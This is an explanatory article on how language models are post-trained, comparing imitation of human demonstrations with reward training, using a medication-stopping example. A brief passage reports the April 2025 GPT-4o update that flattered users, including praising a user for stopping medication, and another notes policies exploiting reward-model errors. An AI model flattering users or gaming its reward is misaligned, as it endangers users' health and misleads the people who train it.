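# Imitating human demonstrations after reward training, and what imitation can teach a language model

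## Demonstrations, rewards and the order of training

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. Developers turn it into an assistant like ChatGPT in two phases. In pretraining, they train it on an enormous amount of text, most of it from the internet. In post-training, they train it to answer people usefully, mainly by two methods. They can train the model to reproduce answers that somebody has already written. They can also have the model write its own answers, have a person or a program score them, and train the model to make the high-scoring ones more likely.

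Since 2022, developers have usually trained language models on human demonstrations first and with rewards second. The opposite order, in which a developer finishes by training the model on human-written answers, is much less well understood. It seems odd, because after reward training the model may already write better answers than its trainers would. It also reopens an older question about how much a learner can gain from imitation.

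### What pretraining leaves undone

A likely continuation of a request is not always an answer to it. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked OpenAI's pretrained model GPT-3, in French, to write a short story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 produced three more writing assignments, including one about a child with an imaginary friend. Those would be plausible next lines on a web page of writing exercises. Users could often get better responses from GPT-3 by wording the prompt carefully, but they had to know how.

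### Copying an answer

A demonstration is a prompt paired with an answer that the model should reproduce. Suppose a user has taken ramipril, a common medicine for high blood pressure, for six weeks. The user now has normal readings and a dry cough, and asks whether to stop. A trainer, meaning someone hired to write good answers, might reply:

> It's important not to stop on your own. Your reading is probably normal because the tablets are working, and it may climb again without them. The cough is a known side effect, so it's worth telling your doctor or pharmacist, who may be able to switch you to a different medicine.

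Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues training a pretrained model on pairs like this. The model still learns to predict the next token, as in pretraining, but only the answer's tokens count towards the loss, the quantity that training reduces, as Zhou explains in a series of articles on post-training. Training raises the probability of "Please" given the user's question, then of "don't" given the question and "Please", and so on to the end of the answer.

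In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with acting for reward, copying an expert's actions by supervised learning has an older name, behaviour cloning. SFT is an instance of it. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* that SFT therefore shares behaviour cloning's weakness, which is that a model that strays into situations the expert never showed can make one error after another.

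Language models can also write demonstrations. Zhou mentions the Stanford Alpaca project, which fine-tuned a model on 52,000 demonstrations written by another language model. This is far cheaper than paying doctors to write medical advice, but whatever the fine-tuned model learns from the demonstrations comes from the other model.

### Scoring an answer

Reward training scores the model's own attempts, sometimes with a program. If the prompt is "What is 17 times 23?", the program returns 1 if it finds 391 in the final answer and 0 otherwise. For a programming task, it runs the model's code against a set of tests. These checks are fast and leave little room for dispute, but they work only when a programmer can write down what counts as correct.

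Nobody can write that program for the ramipril question. One substitute is a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. It is trained on human comparisons. A labeller who sees the trainer's reply above and another that reads "Good news, a normal reading means you can stop" will presumably pick the trainer's. Training then adjusts the reward model to give that reply the higher number. After enough comparisons, the model can score answers that no person has read. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is reward training that uses the scores from such a model of human preferences as the reward.

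Researchers call the model in training the policy, meaning a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. Text sampled from that model is on-policy, and text from any other source is off-policy. The trainer's reply about ramipril is off-policy, and the model might have assigned those exact words almost no probability. If the model writes sixteen replies to the same question, all of them are on-policy, whether they are good or bad. SFT normally uses off-policy text and reward training normally uses on-policy text, but there are exceptions. Zhou describes sampling 64 solutions to a programming problem from a model, running tests on them, and keeping the ten cleanest as demonstrations for the same model to copy.

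### InstructGPT and the usual order

The order of training that became standard goes back to InstructGPT, the family of models that Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI made from GPT-3. They hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, using a screening test that measured, among other things, how well candidates spotted sensitive content and how closely their rankings agreed with the researchers'.

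In the first step, the contractors wrote demonstrations for about 13,000 training prompts. They had written 11,295 of these prompts themselves, and OpenAI's customers had typed the other 1,430 into an early version of the model. Most of the demonstrations were short, with a median length of 18 tokens for the contractors' prompts and 39 for the customers'. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3 on this set for 16 passes. After one pass the model was already overfitting, meaning that it was getting worse at predicting the exact words of unseen demonstrations. Yet further passes kept improving the ratings people gave its answers, even though this stage consisted only of imitation.

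For the second step the contractors ranked answers instead of writing them. On each of about 33,000 prompts a contractor saw between four and nine model outputs and put them in order, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. The researchers trained a reward model on the pairs with the loss

−log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

where x is the prompt, y_w the answer the contractor preferred, y_l the other one, r the reward model's score, and σ the function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A gap of zero between the two scores stands for a coin toss. A gap of 2 means that the reward model gives the better-scoring answer an 88% chance of winning. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, and the finished reward models predicted their choices about as often, so the target was a blurred one from the start.

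The third step needed no new human labels. The SFT model answered about 31,000 customer prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm called PPO adjusted the policy to raise the score. What it maximised was, in the main,

r(x, y) − β log( π_RL(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x) )

averaged over the policy's own answers. Here π_RL(y|x) is the probability that the policy in training gives to answer y, and π_SFT(y|x) the probability that the SFT model gave it. The average of the logarithm is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, which is zero when the two are the same. If the policy makes some answer ten times as likely as it was after SFT, that answer has to earn about 2.3β in extra reward to pay for the change. The demonstrations therefore went on exerting a pull throughout the reward step. Ouyang and colleagues included the penalty because a policy that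 chases a learned reward too hard ends up exploiting the reward model's errors.

Labellers preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3 85% of the time, give or take 3 points, though both had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network). They also preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the full GPT-3. The comparison with SFT alone matters more for the order of training. InstructGPT won about 73% of comparisons against the 175-billion-parameter SFT model, so the reward step added something to imitation. We can't tell from this experiment whether it added more than the same labour spent on further demonstrations would have, because the reward-trained model learned from the labellers' rankings as well as everything the SFT model had.

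Reward training also lowered scores on several public tests of reading comprehension and translation, and the researchers recovered much of the loss by mixing ordinary pretraining text into the reward step. OpenAI's announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), puts the whole procedure at under 2% of the compute and data used for pretraining, and suggests on that basis that the training mostly "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had. This suggestion was influential, though it rests on the relative amounts of compute and data rather than on an experiment.

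Three years later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) still put SFT on ideal responses, written by people or existing models, before reinforcement learning on several reward signals. More recipes have appeared since, and some of those listed in Lambert's *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (2026) put a round of SFT after large-scale reward training.

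### What each method takes from the ramipril question

A checklist falls between a yes-or-no check and a learned reward model. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write checklists for about 20,000 medical questions, based on reference answers. One question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a patient with dangerously acidic blood. The standard formula yields 780 units, but the safe dose is about 150. The checklist gives the most weight to applying the formula and recommending the smaller dose, and a little less to explaining why only a partial correction is wise.

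An invented checklist for the ramipril question, with the weights that Gunjal and colleagues attached to each kind of item, might look like this:

| What the grader looks for | Kind | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Advises against stopping without asking the prescriber | Essential | 1.0 |
| Warns that sudden swelling of the lips or tongue is an emergency | Essential | 1.0 |
| Explains that the medicine may be why the reading is normal | Important | 0.7 |
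| Mentions that a different medicine might not cause the cough | Optional | 0.3 |
| Avoids treating a normal reading as a reason to stop | Pitfall | 0.9 |

The reward is the total weight of the items an answer satisfies, divided by the total weight of all items, so an answer that satisfies every item scores 1. An automatic check on an arithmetic problem works the same way, with a single item. The "Good news" reply scores 0. The trainer's reply has no warning about swelling, so it scores 2.9 out of 3.9, or 0.74.

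SFT trains the model on the whole text of the trainer's reply. Nothing in the pair marks "don't" as more important than "please" or shows that a warning is missing, and the pair doesn't include a bad answer labeled as bad. But one demonstration can supply a sentence that the model would never have come up with. In reward training, by contrast, the model writes a batch of replies, and those that score above the batch's average become more likely, so training acts on the mistakes that this particular model makes. But if none of the replies mentions swelling, the second item on the checklist has no effect, because there is nothing for it to reward.

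Gunjal and colleagues ran both methods from the same small pretrained model and tested the results on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. The model that copied expert answers scored 20.4%, and the one trained on checklist rewards scored 35.9%. The gap is large, but the test somewhat favours the second model, which was trained to cover the points on a checklist and is graded the same way.

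Reward training depends on the score, and the medicine example has a real counterpart. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled*, Gerken's report for the BBC, describes a user who said they told the chatbot about their decision to stop taking medication, and it replied, "I am so proud of you, and I honour your journey". OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It said one likely cause was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which had weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check. The only evidence for the exchange is the user's account, and the update combined several changes, so nobody can attribute the reply to the clicks alone. But a person who wants to hear that stopping is fine will tend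 to click thumbs-up on an answer that agrees.

### Two questions, and the terms to put them in

A final imitation stage is a round of SFT on careful people's demonstrations that follows reward training. It looks attractive after a story like that because it may remove the flattery, but it may also remove useful behaviour that the reward taught. For example, a policy that has learned from the checklist to warn about swelling may stop doing so if it is fine-tuned on the trainer's reply and thousands like it, none of which contain the warning. The model would then move from an answer worth 1 towards an answer worth 0.74. In InstructGPT's reward step, the KL penalty kept the policy close to the model trained on demonstrations. Plain SFT has no matching term to keep the model close to what it learned from the reward, so whatever survives does so for other reasons.

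The other question is whether copying a trainer's answers teaches a model the trainer's judgement. Whoever wrote the ramipril reply knew why the reading was normal, weighed a nuisance against a risk, and would have written something else for a different patient. The reply contains the conclusion but only part of the reasoning. A model that reproduces it perfectly might have learned the reasoning, or might have learned only to sound reassuring and mention pharmacists.

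To make that testable, we can define style as the features of an answer that can be copied without knowing why the answer is right, such as length, layout, warmth, hedging and the stock advice to see a doctor. Judgement means choosing rightly in cases the demonstrations did not cover. Suppose a few hundred demonstrations all tell people not to stop a medicine on their own, and then two new users write in. One takes ramipril and says their tongue has begun to swell. The NHS's *Side effects of ramipril* tells patients to call 999 at once if that happens, and doctors then stop the medicine and do not restart it. The other took paracetamol for a headache that has now gone and asks whether they can stop, which they can. A model that had learned only the style of the demonstrations would calmly tell both users to keep taking the tablets and speak to a pharmacist, which is dangerous advice for the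 first user and silly for the second.

InstructGPT could answer in a good style and still get the substance wrong. When Ouyang and colleagues asked it why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it replied in the measured tone of a reference article, citing "some experts" and other theories, without pointing out that people shouldn't eat socks. They suspected that the training data had too few questions with false premises. They attributed the hedging to their own instructions, which told labellers to reward humility, so style can come from the reward as easily as from demonstrations. But InstructGPT also followed an instruction to write a story about a frog in French, although about 96% of its training data was English, so instruction-following carried over to a language the contractors had hardly used. These are single examples, and the researchers chose the prompts to illustrate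 their points.

A test of judgement also needs a baseline. GPT-3 or any later model may have learned in pretraining that a swollen tongue on ramipril is an emergency, in which case a right answer after SFT is little evidence of what the demonstrations taught. The model should be compared with itself before the demonstrations, or with a copy trained on different ones. Someone also has to decide what counts as a right answer in the new case, which is easy for a swollen tongue but not for much of what people ask an assistant. InstructGPT's contractors disagreed on roughly one comparison in four, even though they had the same instructions.

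## What the imitation loss asks of a model

SFT applies the same loss to every token of a trainer's reply, whether the token carries the medical advice or is part of the phrasing. A model can therefore reduce its loss a lot by learning how trainers phrase things. The size of the reduction depends partly on what share of the tokens are phrasing.

### The loss, token by token

A language model writes one token at a time, so the probability it gives to a whole answer is the product of the probabilities it gives to the tokens in turn. Logarithms turn the product into a sum. For a demonstration of T tokens the SFT loss is

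L = −Σ log π(y_t | x, y_<t), summed over t = 1, …, T

where x is the prompt, y_t the token at position t, and y_<t everything the trainer wrote before it. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A token to which the model gave probability 1 costs nothing, one at 0.5 costs 0.69 nats, and one at 0.1 costs 2.30.

Suppose a trainer's reply contains "you should continue", and after "you should" the model gives "continue" a probability of 0.1, "stop" 0.7 and "halve" 0.2. The model computes these probabilities from scores called logits, one for each token in the vocabulary, and training changes the logits. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) shows that the gradient for each logit is the model's probability for that token, minus 1 if the trainer used that token. Training moves the logits against the gradient, so "continue" gets an upward push of 0.9, "stop" a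 downward push of 0.7 and "halve" a downward push of 0.2. SFT therefore pushes down the model's most probable wrong token without anyone having labelled it as wrong.

The imitation loss pushes down right words just as hard as wrong ones. If the trainer writes "physician" where the model gave "doctor" a probability of 0.9, "doctor" gets a downward push of 0.9. Li and colleagues point out that a low probability for the trainer's word can mean that the demonstration contains something new to the model, or that the model had a good alternative and the trainer happened to choose another word, but the gradient is the same in both cases.

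### One decision in two hundred tokens

Suppose a trainer's answer has 200 tokens and only one of them determines the decision. The model gives each of the 199 wording tokens a probability of 0.5 and the deciding token 0.1. The wording tokens add 199 × 0.693, or about 138 nats, to the loss, and the deciding token adds 2.3 nats, about 1.6% of the total.

Raising the probability of every wording token from 0.5 to 0.55 lowers the loss by about 19 nats, or 14%, but the model still gives the right advice only one time in ten. Raising the probability of the right decision from 0.1 to 0.9 turns a model that is usually wrong into one that is usually right, yet it lowers the loss by only about 2.2 nats, or 1.6%.

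This comparison makes imitation look worse than it is, because the gradient pushes the model towards both improvements at once. The deciding token gets a push of 0.9, nearly twice the 0.5 that each wording token gets. The wording pushes add up to 99.5, so the decision gets under 1% of the total, but pushes on wording often cancel. If half the trainers write "doctor" at some point and half write "GP", a model that gives each word a probability of 0.5 already matches them, and over many demonstrations the pushes towards one word undo the pushes towards the other. If every trainer gives the same advice, the pushes on the decision all point the same way. Once the model has matched the trainers' phrasing, only the decision's part of the loss can still be reduced.

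Two features of real training also favour learning the wording over learning the decision. A phrase like "speak to your pharmacist" fits thousands of demonstrations, but the right decision depends on the medicine and the patient, so only a few demonstrations teach any particular decision. And when developers train on the same demonstrations repeatedly, as OpenAI did 16 times for InstructGPT, the model can keep lowering its loss by memorising which synonym each trainer picked. The loss still gives the decision some weight, but too little. A falling loss is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned to decide well, so developers have to test its decisions separately.

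### What trainers write and what scores well

Here are the two objectives side by side, with both written as something to maximise:

- SFT: log π(y|x), averaged over the trainers' answers
- Reward training: r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ), averaged over the model's own answers

The second line is the objective from InstructGPT's third step, with a reference model π_ref in place of the SFT model. The reference model is usually the one that reward training started from. A larger β makes the KL penalty stronger.

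The KL divergence between two distributions depends on which one is used to take the average. Let p be the trainers' distribution over answers and π the model's. The forward divergence, KL(p‖π), averages log(p/π) over answers that trainers write. Training can't change p, so minimizing this divergence is equivalent to minimizing the SFT loss, as *InverseRLignment* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2024) shows. The divergence becomes very large if trainers sometimes write an answer to which the model gives almost no probability. To reach a low loss, a model therefore has to give non-negligible probability to everything in the demonstrations, including the occasional careless reply.

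The reverse divergence, KL(π‖p), averages log(π/p) over the model's answers. It penalizes the model for writing answers that trainers wouldn't, but not for leaving out some that they would, so a model can do well by giving only one kind of good answer. Sun and van der Schaar explain that computing this divergence requires knowing how likely a trainer was to write each of the model's answers, which nobody knows.

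Reward training with a KL penalty also minimises a reverse divergence, though towards a different target. A little algebra shows that the best possible policy is

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

and that maximising the objective means minimising KL(π‖π*). Each answer keeps its share from the reference model, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score.

Suppose trainers only ever give three different replies to the ramipril question. They give the one that includes the warning about a swollen tongue 20% of the time, a careful one that leaves it out 70% of the time, and the careless "Good news" reply 10% of the time. The scores come from the checklist in the previous section, and reward training starts from a model that gives each reply exactly as often as the trainers do.

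| Reply | Score | Trainers' share, and the target of SFT | Target of reward training, β = 0.1 | Target of reward training, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, with the warning | 1 | 20% | 79% | 98% |
| Careful, without the warning | 0.74 | 70% | 21% | 2% |
| "Good news, you can stop" | 0 | 10% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

The concentration in the table comes from the difference in targets, although people often attribute it to the direction of the divergence. The table would look the same with either direction, because a model flexible enough to match its target exactly brings both divergences to zero. The direction matters when the model can't match its target exactly. SFT then tends to spread probability too widely, and reward training tends to drop some of the good answers.

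Unlike π*, whose formula includes the reference model, the target of SFT does not depend on the model that training starts from. If a developer trained the policy in the fourth column on these trainers' answers until the loss stopped falling, the share of replies with the warning would drop from 79% back to 20%, and the "Good news" reply would return to 10%. Developers stop well short of that, so how much of the effect of reward training a real final imitation stage undoes has to be measured.

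A developer may also want imitation to undo the effect of reward training. Suppose the score comes from users' clicks, and the "Good news" reply gets 1 while both careful replies get 0.5. With β at 0.1, reward training would raise the probability of this bad reply from 10% to about 94%. Imitating the trainers would bring it back down to 10%, so one patient in ten would still get the bad reply.

Some direct evidence suggests that SFT and reward training change a model in different ways. In *SRFT*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with each method and compared its token probabilities on the same prompts before and after training. SFT shifted probabilities across the whole response. Reward training changed them for only a small subset of tokens and left the numbers and the statements in proofs mostly as they were. The demonstrations came from other models with their own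 writing styles, so much of the shift under SFT may be a change of style. Reward training uses text that the model was already likely to produce, so it has less to change.

### Imitation as a reward for an exact copy

We can also view SFT as a kind of reward training. If the reward is 1 when the model's answer matches the demonstration token for token and 0 otherwise, then the expected reward is the probability that the model writes the demonstration. SFT raises that probability.

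SFT and reward training for exact copies differ in step size. Let y* be the demonstration. If an exact copy gets a reward of 1 and everything else gets 0, the gradient of the expected reward is π(y*|x) times the gradient of log π(y*|x). SFT uses only the gradient of log π(y*|x). Jiang and colleagues, following *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025), therefore write SFT as reward training in which an exact copy gets a reward of 1/π(y*|x) and everything else gets 0.

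In the 200-token example, π(y*|x) is about 10⁻⁶¹, so ordinary reward training would need to sample about 10⁶¹ answers to get one reward. SFT doesn't need to search because the trainer supplies the answer, and the factor of 1/π offsets the low probability the model gave it.

Other papers reach similar equivalences. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) treats SFT as a policy gradient on a fixed dataset, in which every demonstrated token has an advantage of 1 (the advantage is how much better an action is than the average one). In *Beyond Imitation* (2025), Li, Vu and colleagues prove that SFT is a special case of inverse Q-learning, which infers a reward from an expert's behaviour, and that a reward for each token can therefore be recovered from the fine-tuned model.

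Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025) derive a weaker relation in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They show that the SFT objective is a lower bound on the expected reward, and that the bound is tight only when the model matches the source of the demonstrations. In the simplest case, the trainer always gives the same answer, the model gives that answer probability p, and the bound follows from p ≥ 1 + log p. At p = 0.99 the right-hand side is also about 0.99. In the 200-token example it is −139, which is uninformative because a probability is never negative.

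Jiang and colleagues conclude that the two objectives are the same and that tricks for one may work for the other. The algebra is right, but the reward in it is very strange, because it gives 0 both to a reply that offers the same advice in different words and to "Good news, you can stop". A checklist would give the first a high score and the second nothing. The equivalence therefore leaves out most of what makes a reward informative, which is its ability to distinguish a nearly right answer from a terrible one. Reward training can also make a whole line of argument less likely when it led the model to a bad answer, whereas SFT makes alternatives less likely only one token at a time, at points along the trainer's answer.

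Dynamic fine-tuning, a method motivated by the factor of 1/π, multiplies each token's loss by the model's own probability for that token, which stops very unlikely tokens from dominating. In the 200-token example, it cuts the push on each wording token from 0.5 to 0.25 and the push on the decision from 0.9 to 0.09. If the model has the decision wrong, this makes the mistake harder to correct.

Zhu and colleagues tested dynamic fine-tuning with 10,000 demonstrations in each of two subjects. In mathematics, the average score of a Qwen2.5 model was 12.6% before training, 16.7% after SFT and 27.8% after dynamic fine-tuning. In medicine, a Llama 2 model went from 31.4% to 33.4% with SFT and fell to 29.2% with dynamic fine-tuning. With 100,000 demonstrations, however, dynamic fine-tuning scored higher than SFT in medicine as well, 38.1% to 35.7%. Zhu and colleagues attribute the drop at 10,000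 demonstrations to the model drifting too far from where it started, and adding a KL penalty raised that score to 42.0%. The difference between subjects may also be partly because the mathematical model had already learned most of the steps, while the medical demonstrations contained facts that the other model hadn't learned and so gave low probabilities, though this alone wouldn't explain the result with 100,000 demonstrations. Under either explanation, the probability a model gives a token is an unreliable guide to whether the token matters.

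### After the first mistake

During SFT, the model predicts each token from the trainer's preceding tokens, but in use it continues from tokens it has written itself. In the 200-token example, every token after the decision trains the model to go on from "you should continue", perhaps by explaining why the reading is normal. In use, the model picks something other than "continue" nine times in ten. It then has to go on from "you should stop", which no trainer has demonstrated.

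Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, analysed this problem with learners such as a program that steers a car in a racing game by copying a human player. Suppose that in the situations the expert gets into, the learner picks a different action from the expert's with probability ε. Over T steps, the bound is

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

where J is the total expected cost and π* here stands for the expert. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the assumptions: each step costs between 0 and 1, and ε is an average over the expert's situations, not the learner's.

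The square appears because a longer task offers more chances to make a first mistake and leaves more steps to spoil afterwards. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a short version of this argument. The first mistake comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), and a learner that never recovers loses the remaining T − t + 1 steps, counting step t itself. With an error rate of one in a thousand, an answer of 200 tokens loses about 19 tokens on average, while an answer ten times as long loses about 1,136, or sixty times as many.

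Ross and colleagues note that the bound is tight, meaning that on some problems the cost grows with the square of the length. But this is a worst case, in which the learner never recovers from a mistake. A driver who drifts towards the kerb can usually steer away from it. If the expert could recover from any single wrong step at an extra cost of at most u, the total extra cost is at most uTε, which grows only in proportion to length when u stays small. In this second bound, however, ε is the error rate in situations that the learner gets itself into. Training on the model's own samples directly helps keep that rate low, whereas copying the expert does not.

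Recovering from a mistake is probably harder to learn from written answers than from driving demonstrations. A person who types "you can stop" and then remembers that the tablets are keeping the reading down will delete the sentence. The finished demonstration contains neither the mistake nor the correction, so a model that makes the same mistake has no example of how to correct it.

The bound also fits language badly because it counts any departure from the expert's action as an error. Our model departs from the trainer's wording about half the time at each of 199 tokens, mostly harmlessly. With ε near 0.5, the bound allows an extra cost of about 20,000 on an answer whose cost can't exceed 200.

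A theorem that Dylan Foster and colleagues proved in 2024 suits language models better. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, restate it. It replaces the count of mismatched tokens with the Hellinger distance, a measure of how far apart two distributions over whole answers are. Suppose that one of |Π| candidate models is identical to the trainers, and that training picks the candidate with the lowest SFT loss on n demonstrations. With probability at least 1 − δ,

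(Hellinger distance)² ≤ 2 log( |Π| / δ ) / n

If the quality of a whole answer runs from 0 to 1, the model's average quality then falls short of the trainers' by at most the Hellinger distance. This bound does not depend on the answer's length. With a million candidates, 10,000 demonstrations and δ at 1%, the shortfall is at most 0.06, whether answers have 20 tokens or 20,000. This figure is only an illustration, since a real network has far more than a million possible settings. On the same scale, Ross and Bagnell's bound would be Tε.

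The bound doesn't depend on length because the token losses add up to the loss on the whole answer. A model that comes close to the trainers on that total can't be making a small, separate error at every position, since those errors would have added up. The quadratic growth with length therefore comes from what Ross and Bagnell assumed about errors and isn't inherent to imitation.

The argument so far depends on the assumption that some available model matches the trainers exactly. Rohatgi and colleagues show that if none does, the problem can return. Even when some available model is close to the trainers, SFT can pick another whose squared distance from them is larger by a factor proportional to length. In the worst case, no other objective that sums a loss over tokens avoids this growth.

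*Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026; not the Jiang and Zhang who wrote the survey) gives an example in which the model's earlier mistakes can't cause later ones, because no token depends on an earlier one. Each answer is 100 tokens long, and each token is a zero or a one. On 99% of prompts, the right behaviour is to flip a fair coin for every token. On the other 1%, it is to write 100 ones. The model has a single adjustable parameter. At 0, it flips fair coins on every prompt, so it is perfect on the common prompts and almost never right on the rare ones. At 1, each token is a one with probability 0.525 on common prompts and 0.731 on rare ones.

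SFT turns the dial all the way to 1. This lowers the loss by 38 nats on each rare prompt, or 0.38 averaged over all prompts, and raises it by only about 0.12 on the common ones. The model's common answers get slightly worse, and it still fails on the rare prompts, where it writes 100 ones about once in 40 trillion tries. Its squared distance from the right behaviour is about four times what it was with the dial at 0, and about 300 times in the version with 10,000 tokens. As in the 200-token answer, many small reductions in loss on individual tokens outweigh what a person would care about.

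Jiang, Zhang and colleagues also describe an efficient algorithm that limits the growth to the square root of length, at least for simple models that write only zeros and ones. Nobody knows how close a large language model comes to these worst cases. It is flexible enough to fit most people's phrasing very well, which helps, and the demonstrations for InstructGPT were mostly so short that errors had little room to build up. The same applies to a final imitation stage on short, careful replies. The risk is greater if the reward-trained model still writes thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers, because the trainers' short replies would give it little practice at recovering from mistakes.

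## Where imitation follows reward training in practice

Developers who train a model by imitation after reward training usually do it for one of three reasons. Reward training can produce a model that solves hard problems but writes text that is unpleasant to read. It can also neglect abilities the reward didn't cover, such as creative writing or answering easy questions quickly. And a company that has trained separate models for mathematics, programming and web search may want to release a single model that does all three. A fourth reason would be to use careful people's examples to correct what a model learned from a flawed reward. This is a natural idea after the GPT-4o episode, but published recipes based on it are hard to find.

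### DeepSeek-R1 and readable reasoning

DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, is a reasoning model, meaning it writes out a long chain of working before it answers. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, first trained a model called R1-Zero without demonstrations. They gave the pretrained model DeepSeek-V3-Base problems in mathematics, programming and logic, and rewarded it for correct final answers and for marking off its working in the required format. Its score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But R1-Zero's working was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, and the model was weak at writing and open-ended questions, which the reward didn't cover.

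DeepSeek then built R1 in four stages:

1. SFT on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning produced a model called Dev1. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), the examples included answers by R1-Zero that human annotators had corrected.
2. Reward training on reasoning problems produced Dev2. The reward now included the share of words in the target language, to discourage mixing.
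3. SFT on a much larger and broader set produced Dev3.
4. Reward training on reasoning problems and general requests together produced R1.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on post-training, puts the third-stage training set at about 800,000 samples, roughly three quarters of them reasoning problems. Dev2 wrote the reasoning answers. Many of the other samples came from the SFT data of DeepSeek-V3, the company's ordinary chat model. DeepSeek says an earlier model wrote the general answers in that data and people checked them. DeepSeek ran the third stage on the original pretrained model instead of Dev2, so whatever Dev2 had learned from the reward could reach Dev3 only through the answers Dev2 wrote.

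Guo and colleagues tested the model after every stage. These are some of their scores, in per cent:

| Test | R1-Zero | Dev1 (SFT) | Dev2 (reward) | Dev3 (SFT) | R1 (reward) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, mathematics | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| Aider-Polyglot, programming | 12.2 | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
| IF-Eval, following instructions | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
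| AlpacaEval 2.0, preferred answers | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| SimpleQA, short factual questions | 30.3 | 17.8 | 28.2 | 24.9 | 30.1 |
| C-Eval, Chinese exam questions | 92.8 | 85.7 | 91.9 | 86.4 | 91.8 |

Dev1 follows instructions far better than R1-Zero but scores 19 points lower on AIME, which Guo and colleagues attribute to the small size of the first SFT set. The second SFT set was large and came mostly from a reward-trained model, and this time the AIME score rose slightly, by four points, or about one question out of 30. Programming scores improved a lot, probably because the new set included software engineering data, but scores on the two knowledge tests fell.

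The biggest jump on AlpacaEval came from the last reward stage, not from imitation. That jump may overstate R1's improvement, because DeepSeek-V3 had judged the pairs of answers that trained the helpfulness reward model, using a prompt format from ArenaHard. Like AlpacaEval, ArenaHard has a language model pick the better answer. R1's ArenaHard score rose from 75.6% to 92.3% in the same stage. None of the tests in the table measures readability directly, so we can't tell how much of R1's more readable working came from demonstrations and how much from the language reward.

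### Choosing demonstrations from a model's own answers

DeepSeek picked Dev2's answers by rejection sampling, the method in Zhou's programming example: the model writes several answers to each prompt, and only those that pass a check become demonstrations. If c(x, y) is 1 when answer y passes and 0 when it fails, the answers that remain follow the distribution

π_kept(y|x) = π(y|x) · c(x, y) / P(pass|x)

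where P(pass|x) is the share of the model's answers to prompt x that pass. The survivors keep their proportions relative to one another.

In the ramipril example with β at 0.1, reward training produced a policy that warned about a swollen tongue in 79% of its replies. If the check keeps only replies with the warning, the target of SFT becomes 100%, compared with 20% when the demonstrations were the trainers' own replies. A round of SFT on selected samples therefore pushes the model further in the direction the reward had already pushed it.

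Anything the model learns comes from the developer discarding some of its answers. If the developer kept every answer and continued training the same model, the training updates would at first cancel out on average, because the answers already occur with the probabilities the model assigns them.

Like reward training, the method can't supply an answer that the model never gives. If a model solves a problem 10% of the time, 16 attempts include at least one success 81% of the time. If it solves the problem once in a thousand attempts, the figure is 1.6%. Unless the developer corrects for this, easy problems dominate the training set. Checking only the final answer also lets through lucky guesses with bad reasoning. When Alibaba prepared the first SFT set for its Qwen3 models, it removed wrong answers as well as those that repeated themselves, showed signs of guessing, mixed languages, or reached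 one conclusion in the reasoning and gave another in the summary.

### Adding quick answers to a reasoning model

Alibaba trained Qwen3's two largest models in a sequence much like R1's. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), it first ran a short round of SFT on reasoning generated by its earlier model QwQ-32B, then did reward training on only 3,995 problems with automatic checks. Over 170 steps of reward training, the largest model's AIME 2024 score rose from 70.1% to 85.1%.

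The result was a model that reasoned at length, which wastes time on simple requests such as finding a synonym. In the third stage, "thinking mode fusion", Alibaba continued SFT on the reward-trained model to add a second mode in which it answers immediately. A flag in the user's message selects the mode. The demonstrations of long reasoning came from the reward-trained model by rejection sampling, which Alibaba says was meant to keep the extra SFT from compromising the model's performance. The developers evidently thought that SFT on reasoning from people or other models might do harm.

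The quick answers covered programming, mathematics, creative writing, role-play, translation and more. The developers describe this set as carefully curated and say they assessed its quality with automatically generated checklists, but they don't say who or what wrote the answers. A fourth stage used rewards to train the model on more than 20 kinds of task, including obeying the flag.

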